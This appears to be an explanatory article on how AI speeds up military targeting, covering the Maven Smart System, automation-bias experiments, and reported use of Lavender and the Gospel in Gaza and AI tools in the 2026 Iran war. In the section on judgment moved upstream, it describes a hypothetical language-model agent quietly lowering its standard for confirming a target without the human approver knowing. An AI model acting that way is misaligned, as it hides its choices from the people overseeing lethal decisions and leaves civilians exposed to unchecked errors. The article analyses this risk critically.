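# How AI speeds up military targeting, and what that does to human judgment

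## What is the kill chain, and how does AI shorten it?

Armed forces use AI to cut the time and labour needed to go from noticing a target to striking it. Where the software only advises, a person still approves each attack. That approval may become a formality if the person has too little time to think, sees too little of the evidence, or has got used to accepting what the software proposes.

The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps in an attack. US forces count six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out what staff must do at each. To see where software has come in, suppose a drone films a truck parked under trees beside a road, and the staff watching use the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, which the data-analysis company Palantir built.

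### One truck, six steps

Finding the truck used to depend on analysts watching video, and there were too few of them. In the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Now computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, scan the video and put a yellow box round the truck on an analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. Commanders decide beforehand what sort of thing the drone should look for.

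To fix the truck, the staff identify it and locate it precisely enough to hit. They point more sensors at it and compare the results. Before Maven, this could mean checking several unconnected systems, and even paper printouts from terminals in different places. The software now shows video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. A human still decides what the object is, and that decision is harder than the yellow box suggests. Air Force doctrine distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of object it is, and, where possible, what it intends. An image model that labels the object "truck" addresses only the second level.

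If the truck drives off, someone must keep a sensor on it. If they lose it, they have to fix its position again, and perhaps find it again. Software can help follow a moving object, but a person decides whether this truck is worth a drone that other units also want.

The fourth step, itself called "target", can take the longest. Staff check the truck against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war. They estimate the harm to civilians, pick a weapon and seek approval. An algorithm in Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the software then sends the request up the chain of command. People still decide whether the strike is lawful and whether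 the likely civilian harm is excessive. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that AI should support human assessments of proportionality and military necessity without replacing them.

To engage, the staff confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, one user picks the detection, compares the aircraft and orders the strike without changing systems. After the strike, sensors record what is left. Maven shows the live feeds and stores the damage assessments, and Crifasi thinks additional models could help estimate the damage. A person judges whether the strike achieved its purpose and whether to attack again.

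On this account, AI saves time mostly by fetching and moving information faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding chief, said in March 2026 that before such software his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If he is right, software can speed up the chain a great deal without changing the analysis. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions with no loss of rigour or judgment. That may be so, but it depends on whether commanders use the hours they gain to give analysts longer on each possible target or to give them more targets to assess.

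### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about early enough to schedule. Planners work roughly three to four days ahead and put the results into the air tasking order, the daily plan of missions. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for that plan. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners can keep a mission on call for a target that moves. Both kinds involve the same work, but dynamic targeting leaves less time for it.

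With a dynamic target, a few minutes can determine whether a strike happens at all, because a truck, for example, may leave or its crew may open fire. Doctrine states that staff may have to complete the whole process in minutes, but that deciding this quickly increases the risk, including to civilians and friendly troops, because nobody has time for detailed coordination. Much of its advice on going faster doesn't require AI. Commanders can set priorities in advance, keep aircraft on call, delegate the authority to engage, and have staff work on several steps at once.

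Strikes on deliberate targets follow a schedule. If a team can now prepare a target file in one hour instead of ten, the mission still flies at the time set in the tasking order, but the team gains nine hours, which it can use to check the file or prepare nine more. The time saved can therefore easily go into longer target lists, and a commander who wants more carefully checked lists has to ask for them.

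The division between deliberate and dynamic targeting is less tidy in practice than doctrine implies. In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, Odom, a retired brigadier general, reports that in multiple Army exercises divisions dropped their deliberate plan on the day of execution and struck targets dynamically. Odom adds that the divisions do not track battle damage separately for the two processes, so they cannot tell which one produced the results. If real operations go the same way, staff make many of their decisions on the shorter dynamic timeline, even after days of preparation.

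### From a chain to a web

Sensor-to-shooter time is the time from detecting a target to firing on it. Much of this time is spent waiting for the data to reach someone who can use it, for a person with authority to decide, and for a weapon to come within range. Faster image recognition shortens only part of the process. Connecting more sensors to more weapons is meant to shorten the rest. In a fixed chain, a drone reports to its assigned headquarters, which sends its assigned aircraft. In a "kill web", any suitable sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon, so a satellite's sighting of a truck might go straight to a nearby artillery battery.

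The Pentagon has pursued this since 2019 as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2. It now calls the effort CJADC2, adding a C for "Combined", which means with allies. The term describes a capability that many systems should provide together, and the full version does not yet exist. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the work and had not specified goals for tracking its progress.

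Maven has begun to fill that gap. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a plan to accelerate CJADC2 and called AI-enabled decision-making its "cornerstone" (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). The plan is to address whether to create a dedicated CJADC2 office that would include Maven. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, to deliver CJADC2.

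### Project Maven and what it built

Maven began as a much smaller project in 2017, when Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up a team to bring AI into military operations and put Cukor in charge. The team initially worked on image recognition for footage from drones and other surveillance aircraft. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it.

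The project expanded to the rest of the kill chain through the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. The corps tried the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which developers built software, soldiers used it, and the developers changed it. At least 21 companies took part. This work produced the Maven Smart System, in which image recognition is one of many feeds.

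The Pentagon gave Palantir a $480 million contract for Maven in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In his March 2026 memo, Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. On 22 September, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described this as an order to be carried out by that deadline. A Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, and he linked the increase to the war in Iran. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026)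 reported at the end of November that Poland had bought the system too.

The version of the platform at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The data includes drone video, satellite images, radar, troop records and supply levels. The platform produces a shared map with labelled detections, ranked options for a strike, the strike order, and a record of the damage.

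Language models are a later addition, and they work mostly on what the other parts of the system have produced. An analyst can question the system in ordinary English, have it go through documents, or ask for possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, says the models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of image detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used in this role. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and required its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Crifasi sees a difficulty with any general-purpose commercial model, because it has no inherent grasp of what the Army means by "destroy", which is to leave a target unable to perform its main function for the rest of the mission.

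In early tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. Those figures are out of date, since CSIS reports that performance has "improved dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no new accuracy figure. The public evidence on how far and how fast Maven has spread is much better than the evidence on its error rate.

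### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known measure of how many staff Maven saves comes from Probasco. Using Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

By Probasco's account, the two cells performed alike, so this is a hundredfold reduction in staff. She does not say that the 20 worked a hundred times faster. She also does not break down what "performance" covered, and she is comparing an exercise with a war. Still, she makes clear what she is measuring, which later accounts do not always do. CSIS correctly quotes her figure as a measure of productivity, but the same article includes multipliers for other things. It opens with the more than 1,000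 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war, "a tenfold increase" on what was possible before Maven. Further down, an unnamed official credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. "Tenfold" therefore refers to the number of targets in one place and to speed in another, and a reader could easily take the hundredfold figure for speed as well.

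The difference matters for judgment because, if 20 people handle what 2,000 once handled, each target gets about a hundredth of the human working time, however long it waits between detection and firing. That may be harmless if software has taken over only the fetching, but a cut this large may also reduce the time people spend on analysis. If Cukor's estimate of 3 percent holds for the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did 60 people's worth of analysis, and the new cell has only 20 people in all. Both numbers are rough, and the old cell surely had staff who were not analysts, so the comparison suggests this possibility but proves nothing about Maven.

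Army leaders hope to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. Nobody has reported reaching that goal. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Advice and autonomy

Maven is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends options for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. With the truck, Maven displays a yellow box and a list of aircraft, and nothing happens until a person gives the order. An autonomous munition might instead patrol the road with instructions to attack vehicles of a certain type, and hit the truck without anyone having looked at it. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, addresses the second kind of system.

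People usually call the first arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each attack. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) reports that the Pentagon maintains it uses AI this way. However, writers don't all use these terms the same way. Crifasi says that commanders must remain the final arbiters of lethal force and calls this "human-on-the-loop", but others reserve that phrase for a person who only supervises and can step in.

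Software could also move from one kind of system to the other without anyone building a new weapon. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven, as a permanent programme, could in theory start "doing targeting off of it". Maven now produces targets for people to review. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a project called Agent Network in June 2026 to advance AI in battle management, decision support and targeting. As long as a person must order each strike, such software remains decision support, even if it does all the other work.

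## How can a person approve every strike and still not exercise judgment?

A person exercises judgment in approving a strike only if they could have refused it for a reason of their own. That requires time to examine the evidence, willingness to disagree with the software, and enough information to find a reason to refuse. AI can reduce each of these even when a person still approves every strike.

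### Less time for each target

Suppose a headquarters has to review N targets in H hours and has k review teams, each working on one target at a time. On average, each target gets kH/N hours of a team's attention. US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Ten teams reviewing that many targets in 24 hours would have an average of 14.4 minutes for each. Giving every target an hour would take about 42 teams working around the clock.

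The formula is only an illustration, and it fits dynamic targeting best, since staff can review deliberate targets weeks before a war. Software can reduce the time reviewers have for each target in two ways. It finds more targets (a larger N), and it gives commanders a reason to employ fewer people (a smaller k), as in the exercise where 20 staff did the work of 2,000.

The person approving a strike may have only seconds to decide. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2021), a paper for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, reports that AI and autonomous systems cut sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in a 2020 Army test called Project Convergence. A general involved in the test stressed that a human still approved the shot, but the 20 seconds covered the whole sequence, so that person had only part of that time to decide.

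Hurrying makes people worse at this kind of work, aside from any effect of trusting the machine. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants answered correctly 90.4 percent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high. Most of the extra errors were things they failed to spot. Someone hurrying through drone video could similarly miss a child beside a truck.

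### Automation bias and its opposite

A reviewer who has time to check a target may still not check it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET report, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system and warns that it can persist despite contradictory information. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software labelled a military truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's correct advice.

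During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, with humans in the loop both times. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, writes in the center's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that automation was part of why the operators didn't understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, the military went from relying on the Patriot too much to effectively taking it offline for the rest of the invasion.

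CSET compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of AEGIS, the combat system on its warships. It concluded that organisations can use the same technology quite differently, and that their training, doctrine and procedures can create or limit automation bias. If so, commanders are partly responsible for their operators' bias.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct military evidence. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The data on the public come from the nine-country survey behind *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

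Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, its wing tips and its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They first answered on their own. In most rounds, they then got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones they had sometimes hidden a feature completely, so nobody could check the advice.

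Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the trials analysed (20 of 516), and members of the public in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). The researchers counted correct AI advice as rejected in about 45 percent of trials in both groups. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

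A regression in the same paper gives higher rates for following wrong advice, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. These rates are higher mainly because the regression covers only trials where the advice was wrong. The lower rates are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice. The advice was wrong in about half of those, so the same mistakes make up about twice the share in the regression. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and attitudes to AI. The higher rates are the relevant ones for targeting because they measure how often people follow the software when it is wrong.

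The 45 percent is harder to interpret. The number of trials behind it matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, not just those where the advice contradicted the person, so it seems to include people who were already right and got advice that agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues also note that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The figure therefore doesn't show that cadets turn down good advice nearly half the time. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent probably understate how often people abandoned a correct answer, because some had made the mistake before the advice arrived.

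The participants were students answering a survey, and no lives depended on their answers. The public took it in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had spread widely, so the comparison cannot show that military training explains the gap. Ten rounds are also too few for anyone to get used to a system that is nearly always right. That matters because a review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Everyone worked under time pressure, but the researchers did not test its effect separately from that of image difficulty.

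### Experiments that vary the time

Other researchers have varied how much time people have to decide, though with civilian tasks. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens. People who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding over-relied on it more than people in the other conditions did, but only under time pressure. An earlier experiment, in which 159 people alternated between working with and without a timer, gave mixed results. After working with the timer, people continued in much the same way without it.

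At West Point, participants committed to an answer before they got any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first. The same cadets might do worse with a screen like Maven's, because they would see the advice before deciding.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and were asked whether both photos showed the same person. They then saw the answer from a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time. The system's answers improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three viewing times. On average, people with the system's help did worse than the system alone. An earlier run with a different test had shown the same pattern, but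 the effects were not statistically significant.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a pathology experiment with 28 participants in which average reliance on AI advice rose slightly under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which time pressure sometimes reduced reliance, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

These findings fall short of the "collapse" of oversight that *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts for people who supervise autonomous systems in realistic conditions. The face-matching study also involved time measured in seconds. None of these studies compared 14 minutes with an hour, so how much a targeting team loses by having the shorter time is a guess.

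### Judgment moved upstream

Even a sceptical reviewer with plenty of time can judge only what they are shown. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on language models could leave such a reviewer with nothing important to decide. These agents break an instruction into smaller tasks, gather data, check the results and repeat until they reach the goal. If an army used one to merge reports from many sensors, the agent would decide which sensor to rely on, when to send another drone and when to consult a person.

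One of her examples fits the truck under the trees. The agent might have a record that shade once made a similar vehicle look a different colour, and so accept a weaker match this time. The approver would then see a confirmed target without knowing that the agent had lowered the standard for confirming it.

She argues that human judgment, whatever else people want from it, should help explain why one target was hit and another was not. Most of that explanation lies in the commander's intentions and the data about possible targets. She concludes that if agents interpret the intentions and select the data, the person who signs off at the end contributes nothing of substance. She compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the accused was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but doesn't mention a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor files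 the charge, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

Davidovic considers whether people could exercise their judgment earlier, when they test the agent, or while it runs, by monitoring it. She argues that testing is too remote from the outcome if the agent revises its plan as it goes, and that monitoring at the agent's speed would itself require AI.

The prosecutor example shows that selecting the evidence matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the final decision has stopped mattering. Davidovic's minimum is that human judgment should form part of the explanation, and the example shows only that the officer's choice was the key part, so the prosecutor's judgment could still be another part. The prosecutor is helpless because she relies on one officer's account, but she could ask whether there was any video. Similarly, an approver who can open the original footage or call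 another unit has evidence that the agent did not select. Intelligence officers have always filtered what commanders see, although a commander can question an officer and hold them responsible.

Stanislav Petrov's case shows the value of an independent source. As Scharre recounted in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker in 1983 when the warning system reported five American missiles. He knew the system was new, and he thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. He had very little time and was facing an alarming red screen, but he could judge the warning using knowledge and radar reports that did not come from that system.

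So Davidovic's conclusion holds where approvers have no other source, or no time to consult one. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, though the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes plans to use them in "kill chain execution".

Simpler software can also narrow the choice. In a 2025 Air Force trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). At ten seconds per solution, one person would need 50 minutes to read the 300 or so for a single problem, so anyone in a hurry has to rely on a filter or ranking to narrow the list.

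### Competition for speed

Scharre thinks competition may prevent commanders from responding to all of this by slowing down. He made this case in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and developed it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, from which *Hyperwar* is an excerpt. If one side reacts faster, the other has to keep up, even if the faster decisions are worse and its officers would rather keep people involved. People become the slowest part of the process, so armed forces hand one task after another to machines. Some Chinese military scholars expect a "singularity", a point when combat becomes too fast for the human brain to follow.

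Scharre also worries about accidental escalation. On stock markets, trading algorithms have reacted to one another so quickly that prices crashed within minutes. Two automated forces might set off a "flash war" in the same way, before anyone could step in. Markets have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can pause a war like that. Convery starts from much the same premise but is less alarmed. He expects that neither side will want to give up the initiative, so some human steps will have to go, and he sees the task as building justified trust in the machines.

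The argument for speed is strongest when a few seconds' delay can be fatal, which is why countries have had automated defences against incoming missiles since at least the 1980s. It is much weaker for long target lists. An ammunition depot does not move, so an enemy's faster software does not force anyone to approve a strike on it in 14 minutes. A commander may want to hit hundreds of targets on the first day, before the enemy can disperse, but the commander is then choosing that pace.

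Scharre himself says armed forces can choose how they use the technology, and in *Hyperwar* he calls a loss of human control unlikely in the near or medium term. The flash war is still an analogy, because armed forces have rarely used even their missile defences in automatic mode.

### Could software give people more time to think?

Scharre thinks automation could also have the opposite effect and give leaders more time to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. They have only minutes, and could have longer if automation processed the warning faster and more reliably. The same could be true of targeting, if software does the routine work and people spend the time they gain on the decision.

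US Air Force trials suggest that software can save a lot of time. In the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, battle managers worked on simulated combat problems with and without new software. In the first sprint, in spring 2025, the software cut the average decision time to a seventh and produced three times as many valid solutions, with error rates similar to those of humans, as Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

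In the second trial, which involved matching weapons to targets, the software made a recommendation in less than ten seconds. In the third, it drew up plans of action in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans. This compares the best tools with typical human performance, so it somewhat overstates the software's advantage.

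Major General Robert Claude, who took part in the trials, was more guarded about the second one in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the software's options would have worked. For example, it might pair a target with an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. A person who knows the weather can catch that, and Claude expects someone will have to check the software's options for the foreseeable future.

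If software cuts the time to draft a plan from 19 minutes to one, the staff have 18 minutes to ask whether they should strike at all. A Canadian officer in the third trial hoped the time saved would go to "the human aspects of warfare". After a later trial, an Air Force researcher said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up operators' mental capacity (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*).

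The published results, however, do not cover what the operators did with the minutes they saved, or how often they caught a bad recommendation. Colonel John Ohlund, who helped to lead the trials, said that the output in the second trial let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", which would mean using the saved time for more strikes.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make the case more carefully. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. A commander facing attacks on several fronts may decide better if she hands some of the analysis to a machine, even one whose workings she cannot inspect. But by default they would leave such systems off unless she would otherwise exhaust the judgment she needs for other decisions, and they expect her to know her own limits.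 They also accept that a person in the loop may be unable to intervene.

Overruling the machine does not always make people safer either. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Telling operators to be more sceptical of software would therefore have helped only in Petrov's case, where the screen was wrong. Still, the Vincennes is weak evidence for faster targeting, because the crew had only minutes to decide and made a bad decision despite having correct information from the machine.

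## What happened when these systems were used in war?

Most of what the public knows about targeting software in war comes from soldiers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Armed forces publish some figures, such as how many targets they struck, and outsiders can check some claims against satellite images and lists of the dead. But neither the Israeli nor the US military has published records of how long its officers spent on each target, or how often they rejected one.

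### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has used two main programs to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites, and Lavender proposes people. On 2 November 2023, less than a month after the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had already boasted in an interview that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that "the machine" produced 100 in a day. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, quotes that interview. It also quotes a former intelligence officer who said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

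Most of what is known about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which six Israeli intelligence officers spoke anonymously. They described a program that gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learns from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for people who resemble them. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

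According to four of the officers, Lavender marked some 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that the program was right about their links to Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One senior officer, whom the report calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man. One officer said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 civilians for each junior militant, while another said up to 20. For some senior commanders, the army allowed more than 100.

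Multiplying these figures suggests that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, but the error rate may not apply to a list of 37,000. B. said that 37,000 was a peak, that the number depended on the threshold, and that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. Lowering it would add people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate was probably higher on those days than in the sample. The error rate also depended on who counted as Hamas, and a source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers. The 3,700 would also include people who were marked but never attacked.

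The check B. described, in which an officer listened for a man's voice, could not have caught the most common mistake. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The officer would still hear a man's voice and approve the target, and listening for longer would not change that.

### What the army denies

The army told +972 Magazine that its programs only assist officers, that an analyst must independently verify every target, and that it weighs the expected civilian harm of each attack individually. It denied that there was a list of tens of thousands of people to kill. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes a statement to the Guardian in which the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

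The army's description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with its own earlier account. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli intelligence data science centre described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold for attack. He added that people make the final decision. The lecture is good evidence of how the program works, but the only public accounts of how carefully officers used it come from the army and anonymous officers.

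The Washington Post reported in December 2024, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times it was enough to confirm that the target was male.

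In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues judge that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They say Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite the Post, whose reporting supports the point about commanders and shows that reviews of a few seconds were not the general practice. But the Post also repeats the claim that reviewers checked only a target's sex, which is the core of B.'s account. Both outlets protected their sources, so some of the same people may have talked to both.

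The accounts are consistent if the shortest checks applied mainly to junior militants early in the war. One officer interviewed by +972 defended that policy, saying a full check was worth the time only for a senior commander. Another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, though a colleague recalled that the permissive rules on civilian deaths lasted longer.

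The Post also found that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish findings by algorithms from findings by people, a problem that longer reviews would not have solved. An internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software misunderstood slang, and Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb. Even a commander who knew about such weaknesses could not tell which reports to doubt.

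### How much was the software, and how much the rules?

Figures that +972 Magazine collected make it possible to compare the pace of Israel's campaigns in Gaza:

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

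In its 2021 campaign, which commanders promoted as the world's first AI war, the Israeli army struck fewer targets a day than in 2012. The software was still new, and data science contributed to only 450 of the strikes, according to a commander's talk that the Post cites. Even so, a machine that produced 100 targets a day did not by itself make the army bomb faster.

After 7 October 2023, commanders made several choices that did not require AI. They authorized bombing any member of Hamas's military wing at home, which officers had previously reserved for senior figures. They also allowed far more civilian deaths. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for one high-level militant. Commanders chose to attack people at home, usually at night, and to use unguided bombs on junior militants because guided ones were expensive.

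However, the new rules would have been hard to carry out without Lavender. B. said the army had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and didn't know who they were. Commanders could have authorised attacks on tens of thousands of people but would have had few names. Lavender supplied the names, and commanders decided how sure an officer had to be and how many bystanders a strike could kill. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* likewise stresses that the system ranks people and that officers approve the strikes.

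*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the hurried reviews to automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. B.'s account points more to the rules. He said he checked "dozens" of targets a day, spending 20 seconds on each. Even 90 such checks would take only half an hour, so he had time for longer reviews unless other duties filled his day. But the army did not require them, and he had come to trust the program.

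Later writing has added little first-hand evidence about these reviews. A May 2026 essay from the Carnegie Endowment still described the Gospel and Lavender as systems "discussed in media reports". In an August 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, the AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf discussed reports of Arabic mistranslations in Israeli targeting. She also argued that the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice, because people tend to rubber-stamp what the software recommends. Her argument fits a check on whether the target is a man, but not an analyst who spends five hours on a recommendation from the same software. Whether the distinction holds in practice therefore depends on the procedure an army sets.

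### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Over the month, they averaged about 430 targets a day, almost exactly Israel's average in the first five weeks of the war in Gaza. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted.

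US officials have confirmed using AI tools in the campaign, but reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents.

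### The school at Minab

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead and identified 123 of them as children, all 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the total at 168. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* places the school inside the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children when the missiles struck.

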